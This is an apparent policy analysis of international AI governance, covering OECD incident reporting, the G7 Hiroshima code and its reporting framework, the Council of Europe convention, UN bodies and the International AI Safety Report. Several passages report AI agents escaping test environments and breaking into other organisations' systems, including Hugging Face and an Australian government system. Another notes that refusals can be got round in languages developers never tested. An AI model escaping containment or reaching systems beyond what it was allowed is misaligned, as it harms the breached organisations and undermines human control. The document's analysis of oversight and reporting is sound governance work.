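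A common risk threshold would need some agreement on how likely and how severe a harm is. In an OECD guest post of 4 December 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé questioned whether governments can wait for that agreement. They note that there is little historical evidence, models change quickly and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. They present a guide for policymakers that proposes making society more resilient instead, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt. The post does not represent the OECD's official views.

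Governments could do much of this without first agreeing on a probability of disaster. That is an advantage because groups cooperate badly when a danger threshold is vague. The approach works best for harms from which a society can recover, such as most cyberattacks. It helps less with loss of control, from which recovery might be impossible.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate group of governments that commissioned practical projects from experts. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD countries' work on AI, and the combined partnership kept the GPAI name. India, which chaired GPAI at the time, takes part without being an OECD member. China is not a member of GPAI or the OECD.

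The merger reduced duplication between two bodies that governments had mentioned together at Bletchley, but it did not narrow their agenda. The partnership's work programme, published by the OECD, includes data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), a policy toolkit for countries outside GPAI, and the effects of AI on agriculture. Work on frontier risk competes with all of these for staff and attention.

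### Defining and reporting AI incidents

Governments need to agree on what an AI accident is to learn from each other's accidents. OECD experts discussed this in workshops between July and October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the OECD published the results as *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The paper defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

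Harm has a broad meaning here. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives a very similar definition that covers injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, human rights violations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Both a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match and a cyberattack by an AI agent could be incidents.

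Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents more broadly than the OECD, counting events that "did or could have caused harm". If an agent escaped from a test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, Wei and Heim would call this an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. The difference matters if a law requires companies to report only incidents, because under the OECD's definition the escape could go unreported. For frontier AI, near misses may be the more valuable evidence, because governments want to learn about dangerous behaviour before it causes a disaster.

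In early 2025 the OECD followed its definitions with a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria are meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and compare incidents across countries and sectors, while each country adapts its response to its own law (OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). This division is sensible because authorities can pool reports only if they record the same things, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file a report.

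The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from news coverage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses its data to put the number of documented incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. This nearly twentyfold increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became, because far more people used AI in 2024 and journalists wrote about it far more often. The figures also combine very different events, so a rise in privacy complaints could hide a change in the number of serious frontier incidents or be mistaken for one.

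A monitor based on news can't pick up what companies don't disclose. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, describes the consequences. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other companies' systems. The public learned of these events from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the breached companies, not through reporting rules.

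In one case, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The OECD's common form could have helped California and the EU record the breach in the same way, but they would still have needed a law that required the company to report it and gave somebody the power to investigate.

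### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan, as generative AI was spreading quickly. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they agreed on guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (*Hiroshima AI Process*, by the American policy group CAIDP).

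The voluntary code asks developers to take 11 actions. These include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting their models from theft, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and investing in safety research.

Of the texts discussed here, this one is closest to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. It applies to the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). It lists risks of misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, and a form of loss of control, in which models copy themselves or train other models. The G7 had named these risks before the summit opened.

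In March 2024 G7 ministers met in Trento, Italy, and committed to finding a way to follow up on the code. They then asked the OECD to develop mechanisms to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code by organisations, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched a reporting framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

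### What companies tell the OECD

In the first version of the framework, companies answered 39 questions in seven sections. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), they described how they found and evaluated risks, how they handled security weaknesses and incidents, what they published about their systems, and who was responsible internally. Other sections covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

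The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the company's name. It states beside its list of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers first. The process the G7 called monitoring therefore consists of collecting and publishing companies' own statements.

By 19 November 2026 the list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, which all attended the session on safety testing at Bletchley, had no report in either year.

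Many of the other organisations are far from the frontier. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, a marketplace for freelance workers and, in both years, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. They can take part because the OECD's reporting framework has a much wider scope than the code it supports. Bogen and colleagues explain that the framework was open to any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI, but that the OECD defined "advanced" in roughly the same words it uses for AI systems in general. A wide membership spreads good habits and makes the scheme look successful, but it also makes the number of reports a poor guide to how much governments know about frontier models.

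The rules also exclude some frontier developers. In the version that Bogen and colleagues studied, an organisation had to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the AI Principles, so a developer based in China could not take part.

When the OECD launched a revised framework in May 2026, more than 50 organisations promised to complete a report with it (OECD (2026)). About 20 had done so by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Organisations that submit reports by 15 January 2027 will still be included in the next OECD analysis.

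### What the reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Many organisations hired or assigned people to attack their own systems in search of weaknesses. Most told users when AI was involved, but few had made much progress on technical markers such as watermarks. Some participants said that writing their reports had been useful because it made technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other.

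Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey of the wider AI community, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The team included Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, and Elham Tabassi, who co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents, so the criticism does not come from people hostile to the project.

They found the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on links to their own policy documents and were vague about how those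 policies worked in practice.

The problem was partly that many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could truthfully answer that it had a process for assessing risk without showing whether the process worked. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking for numbers where possible, giving examples of good answers, and stating which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked.

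Participants strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it could punish honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits to three failures would look worse than one that mentions none. But if readers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, careful developers gain little reputation from taking part. Independent checks would help with both problems, because companies could no longer look better by leaving failures out. Checks would also cost more and might deter some companies.

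The revised framework, HAIP 2.0, addresses some of these complaints. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, and organisations answer according to whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems (OECD's *Inside AI risk management*). This makes it possible to count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published by two of its analysts on 1 December 2026, provides such a count for AI agents. Of 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those described specific practices for identifying the risks from agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

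The low figure matters in a year when agents escaped from test environments, because the damage an agent can do depends largely on what it can reach. However, the figure reflects only what organisations chose to write down. Some may assess the whole system without saying so, and others may report assessments that were done badly.

The G7 has also tried to widen support for the code. Bogen and colleagues reported that by January 2026, a "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region backed the process. These governments support the principles but have not agreed to require reports from companies in their territory. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or fund projects. That would give companies a commercial reason to report without a new law.

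### The G7 in 2026

G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency, and recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI in cyber activity and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7 (2026)). They praised the revised reporting framework. They also planned discussions with the OECD and the Network, the group of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, to make risk assessment methods easier to compare. These talks could be useful because the OECD has the companies' descriptions of their methods and the Network's members have experience testing models. The ministers mentioned design flaws but not loss of control, and they described their approach as "pro-innovation".

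G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. Because of what the newest frontier models can do, they also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. Unlike many summit texts, it gives named groups concrete tasks, but those tasks are limited to finance and cybersecurity.

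*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on the last day of the Evian summit, the first time AI company leaders had done so. Access to American models was a main topic. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced US models (*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, techpartner.news, 2026).

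This episode supports the argument that a few countries' laws can control much of frontier AI. One government stopped two models everywhere within days, which neither the OECD nor the G7 has the power to do. Other governments were uneasy because they had no say in the decision and their companies and public services lost the models too. Bitter describes G7 members as wanting both closer cooperation with the United States and less dependence on it. He also points out that China is not part of the G7.

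### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and several, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it.

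Unlike the other texts in this section, the convention creates legal duties, but only for states that ratify it. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A ratifying state must have ways to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Parties report to a conference where they discuss how the convention is working, but the convention has no inspectorate and does not provide for fines.

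The Council of Europe's convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, including every major frontier developer in its ordinary business, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators needed this choice to keep countries with very different legal traditions in the agreement, and it lets a state leave its developers under mostly voluntary rules.

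There are three exemptions:

- States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

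The last exemption, for research, matters most for frontier AI. Developers discover many dangerous capabilities while a model is still in the laboratory, and an agent that escapes during a test has not been released. A state could argue that the convention covers such a test because it might affect people's rights, but it would have to do so after something had gone wrong. The convention was meant to protect citizens from unfair or unaccountable uses of AI, which officials at Bletchley had expected the Council of Europe to deal with. An exemption for research is reasonable for that purpose.

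### Technical standards

Participants at Bletchley also discussed standards bodies, especially the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These bodies publish technical documents that experts from national standards organisations agree on. Companies adopt the documents voluntarily, but laws and contracts can refer to them, which can make them hard to avoid.

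The best-known standard in this field is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, whereas the Hiroshima reports have no such certification. But the certificate covers only the company's management, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a particular model can help someone build a biological weapon. A standard for that would first need a test that scientists trust.

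### Which outputs deal with frontier risk?

| Output | What it applies to | What it covers of frontier risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | All AI systems | Safety in general; since 2024, the ability to override or decommission a system | None |
| OECD incident definitions and framework | All AI systems | Frontier incidents, recorded in the same way as others | None |
| AI Futures paper | Possible future developments in AI | Cyberattacks, races between developers, mismatched objectives | None; expert advice |
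| Hiroshima code | The most advanced AI systems | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations of all kinds that develop or deploy AI | Companies' own thresholds, tests and controls on agents | None; the OECD does not verify reports |
| Evian leaders' statement | AI, with tasks on frontier models | Cybersecurity and risks to finance | None |
| Council of Europe convention | AI systems that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Nothing specific | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
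| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Nothing specific | None, unless a law or contract requires it |

The outputs that deal most directly with frontier risk have no legal force, and the Council of Europe's convention, which can bind states, was designed for other harms. This is partly because the OECD and the Council of Europe began their work before frontier AI was a separate political topic. Another reason is that governments could agree on human rights duties that mostly restated existing law, whereas a binding rule on frontier models would have imposed new costs on a handful of companies, most of them American.

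Work that isn't specific to frontier AI can still be useful for frontier safety. A regulator that wants to require reports of escaped agents can take its definitions from the OECD, and one that wants to question a developer can start from the company's Hiroshima report. The OECD has the staff and routines to keep both up to date, unlike the summits, which have a new host each time. The reports would be easier to use this way if the OECD separated frontier developers from everyone else and asked them fewer, harder questions, such as which thresholds their latest model had reached and who outside the company had checked.

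## What does the United Nations add, and for which countries?

Wealthy countries make up most of the OECD and all of the G7, and much of the world had no part in what those groups produced. In October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body to propose how a wider group could govern AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the OECD (2025).

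### The countries left out

The UN advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. For the report, it selected seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted the countries that were party to each. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all of the initiatives, 68 to some, and 118 to none. Most of the 118 were in the global South.

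The first number isn't very informative, because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to everything. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on the sample, because the advisory body left out UN texts. These were a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and almost every country had a part in them. The 118 countries were therefore outside the agreements that smaller groups made, but that doesn't mean their governments had never discussed AI.

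The United Nations also treats all participating countries alike. At the 2023 summit, by contrast, Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the ten countries that agreed to the plan for testing models the next day.

In July 2026, well over 150 countries sent delegations to a UN meeting on AI governance. That same month, Inter Press Service was still reporting the outdated figure that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions".

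### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

That meeting came out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. The advisory body's seven recommendations partly inspired the Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly carried out the Compact's main promises on AI in resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its yearly report.

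The panel only summarises evidence, but even its membership was contentious. The General Assembly approved the 40 names on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries run jointly. The United States voted against, and 72 member states did not vote.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. All 193 member states could attend but not all did, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum where they all sat at the same table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service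 (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, about six times as many countries took part as at Bletchley.

The Dialogue cannot make decisions that bind governments or companies. Its mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open and inclusive discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It has no power to test models, investigate incidents or demand documents. The co-chairs wrote the summary of the Geneva meeting themselves, so no state is committed to anything in it.

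The Dialogue has a more modest role. It gives every government the same scientific assessment at the same time, including those without their own experts. It also gives small states a regular place to question large ones. They can question companies there too, because a government and an outside organisation jointly chair each thematic discussion.

Frontier risk gets only part of this attention. Safe and secure AI was one of four themes in Geneva, which also included AI's social and economic effects and the gap between rich and poor countries. CADE lists the recurring topics from the co-chairs' summary as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and cooperation, but not misuse or loss of control. This is roughly what governments asked for, since the mandate also ties the Dialogue to the UN's development goals. Two months later, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the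 UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed and that the task was to act on it.

The second session will be in New York in May 2027, when governments also review the Compact.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, though China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, initiated by the UK, and a second in December 2024, initiated by the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

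*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, where investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

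Four guests briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and leads the International AI Safety Report, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each proposed.

All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, plus secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system limited to incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, went furthest and suggested that companies should have to share the full record of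 what an agent did.

Altman and Amodei both called for common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and control it, which comes close to the proof-of-safety idea that governments put off at Bletchley. Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licences for frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that a race prevents them from slowing down.

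Delangue instead saw the greatest danger as asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI to spread capability and control. This would help countries without an AI developer of their own, but developers could not recall the models once they were released, as Bletchley participants feared.

The governments disagreed more than the guests did. The United States rejected international controls, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The Russian representative said each state should decide on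 its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Security Council itself should act, because any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within its remit. He said it should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. His argument about the Council's authority is sound, but the day before he spoke, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). With an American veto, and probably a Russian one, a binding resolution on frontier models looks out of reach for now.

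A system for reporting incidents has better prospects. It would restrict nobody's research, and the companies that would have to report incidents have publicly asked for it. They might like it less in practice, because an honest report can embarrass a company and reveal what its unreleased model can do.

### The Bridgetown summit

At the same General Assembly session, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN and the Barbadian government held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. At the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

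According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He described it as something countries could use to build national safety systems.

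Those two descriptions are in tension, because independent evaluation of an advanced model requires access to it, and a framework that is neither treaty nor regulation cannot make a developer give access. The oversight would depend on companies' consent or on the laws of the few countries where they are based, above all the United States. The parts about shared terms, testing methods and help for poorer countries do not have this problem, and governments could plausibly agree on them in a year.

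The deadline would fall in November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to push for it. The New York session of the Dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June are two chances to make progress before then.

The Bridgetown summit was much smaller than the Geneva Dialogue. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's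 *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne linked the summit to an earlier call by her president and Norway's prime minister for control of such models.

The most concrete proposal was to create shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies should work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through these pools. Sharing makes sense because the chips are expensive and a small country would leave its own idle much of the time.

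A basic pool of GPUs could run open models, so that local researchers could adapt them or test them thoroughly, but it would not let anyone train a frontier model. It would help much less with closed models, which run on the developer's own machines. However many GPUs a government has, it needs the developer's cooperation to test those models properly, and often a version without the usual safeguards.

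The Call to Action has a related weakness because "AI capacity" can mean either people who know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, or data centres and training courses for programmers. Both are worth having, but a donor could fully comply with the Call by funding only the second kind, which would leave the country no better protected from frontier risks.

### What countries without frontier developers want

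Governments that buy AI from abroad want to know whether it is safe. The UN's scientific panel warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and noted that the companies that make the models still do many of the safety assessments themselves (The Next Web, 2026). France, a richer country, has raised a similar concern. President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should be able to check the models it uses without relying on a few companies (China Daily).

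They also need people who can respond when something goes wrong. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital network in one of the countries without a team, there might be nobody there whose job was to deal with it.

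Early warning would cost much less than computing power or new institutions, but even well-connected countries rarely get it. According to a headline in The News International, Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system and that the government had learned of this only months later. Australia attended the Bletchley summit and belonged to the small group that planned joint testing. If it had to wait months, a country outside every group can hardly expect a prompt warning.

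Part of the trouble is that few governments collect such reports. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information through August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and less well on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample is small and public documents can miss what officials do in private, but the result fits the gaps in Californian and European rules that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

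Barbados wants more than information. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in Bridgetown that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch is technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it would not stop copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, or an agent attacking from abroad. Using the switch would also seriously disrupt a country's public services if they had been built around the model. Anthropic's customers faced similar disruption when the company shut down two models in June.

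Many developing countries worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre asks for financing, measurable progress, and capacity-building so that the global South can use AI for development. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, wanted small island states included in global AI initiatives from the outset and warned that access means little without the capacity to use and sustain the technology (reported in The Tribune's *Bastian*, 2026). These governments would probably give little support to a UN framework that dealt only with catastrophic risk, which is a practical reason to combine it with money and computing power.

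### What they can offer

The UN's clearest contribution is testing in languages that developers neglect. People speak about 7,000 languages, and most have little written material for training or testing a model. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* points out that these languages are underrepresented in benchmarks as well as in data, so a developer may not notice how badly its model performs in them. In a brief published the day before Bridgetown, the UN panel noted that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fail.

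Safety tests in languages that developers have not covered would help more people than the speakers of those languages. If a model refuses to explain in English how to make a toxin but answers in a language its developer never tested, anyone with a translation tool can get round the refusal. A test in Yoruba or Haitian Creole can therefore close a gap that threatens people in London or Beijing. Native speakers can also do such tests better and more cheaply than a distant developer.

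A local tester who speaks the language fluently can see that a model has answered a question it should have refused, but judging whether the answer would help someone build a weapon takes a specialist and often secret information. Local teams would therefore need to work with experts elsewhere, with the local teams finding the failures and the experts assessing how serious they are.

These countries are also customers. Macron argued in a message to Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the safety principles of his recent declaration, the Paris Call, before they get access to markets. Barbados can't impose much on OpenAI on its own, but several dozen countries might if they all set the same purchasing conditions. They would first need to agree on those conditions, and the UN is one of the few places where they all meet.

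### Small groups or everyone?

The best argument for small groups is that only a few governments have frontier developers on their territory. An agreement among those governments could cover most of the danger, and signatures from 180 more countries would add little.

Small groups can also share more sensitive details. A useful report on a dangerous capability may describe how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack, and no responsible government would send that to 192 others. Small groups are also faster. At Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and the companies settled their testing plan in a day, while the UN took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first session of the Dialogue. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that attempts to consolidate AI governance are premature, because many separate efforts can adapt more quickly to a technology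 that nobody fully understands.

But the groups that move fast have not included everyone who controls a frontier model. China took no part in the testing plan and belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. A group without one of the two leading AI powers can build trust among friendly countries, but it cannot ease the rivalry that tempts governments to take risks. The United States and China both take part in the UN, and their public disagreements there are at least a starting point.

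Supporters of universal membership often appeal to fairness. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, and Brazil's President Lula accused technology companies of bypassing the UN. Fairness matters, but the need to cover every country is a stronger argument, because it should also persuade a government that cares only about its own safety. Containment depends on the least careful country, and a new developer could set up in a country that never signed anything, so the countries outside a small group are the ones its members should worry about. Those countries are more likely to enforce rules that they helped to write.

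Universal membership makes ambitious agreements harder to reach. Russia insists on consensus, and when every government has to agree, an agreement can go no further than the least willing one will accept. The agenda also grows with the number of participants. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) calls for coordination that spreads AI's benefits and prevents a concentration of power as well as reducing harm, and most UN members would agree. These aims are reasonable, but together they leave less time to discuss loss of control than the roundtable at Bletchley had.

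Governments can use different forms of coordination for different tasks. Tests that involve dangerous knowledge should stay within a small group with secure laboratories. Definitions, basic testing methods and warnings should be shared with every country, since they become more useful as more countries use them and most can be public. Qiao and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask for evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies that more countries can use.

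Under such a division, the small group could decide what everyone else may know. Its members would have reasons to withhold bad news about their own companies' models, and outsiders could not tell whether a lack of warnings meant the models were safe. One remedy would be to let any government request a test, in its own language or for a use that worries it, and be told at least whether the model passed. Another would be a deadline for warning every country affected by an incident. Either remedy would require the United States to agree, because most of the companies that hold the information are American.

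## Can a joint scientific report give governments a shared understanding of the risks?

Most governments cannot test frontier models themselves, so they rely on others' accounts of the risks. Since 2024 they have had a joint account, the International AI Safety Report, and in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel added another. These two accounts have given governments common terms and shared evidence, but not an agreed estimate of how likely a disaster is. In the invented race game, a government's best choice depended heavily on that estimate.

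### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

Governments at Bletchley asked for the report in November 2023, and Bengio's team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* called it the first time the international community had jointly supported a shared scientific understanding of the subject.

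The first full edition, nearly 300 pages long, came out on 29 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit. The text was finished in late 2024. OpenAI then announced a model called o3, which did well on an abstract reasoning test that many experts had thought "out of reach", as Jackson reported in *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (2025). The main text was therefore partly out of date when it appeared, and Bengio had to add a note about o3.

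That October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a short update on capabilities and their implications. They wrote that AI was moving too quickly for "a single yearly publication to keep pace". In November they issued a second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), on safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio explained that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that the narrower scope would complement the UN panel. The edition also adds forecasts and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to much faster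 progress.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

More than 30 people write the report, most of them from universities and research institutes. Specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, to civil society groups, and to companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

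Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one representative. Australia's was Professor Bronwyn Fox, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). The representatives give only technical feedback. No government can remove text it dislikes, because the writing team has full discretion over the content and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

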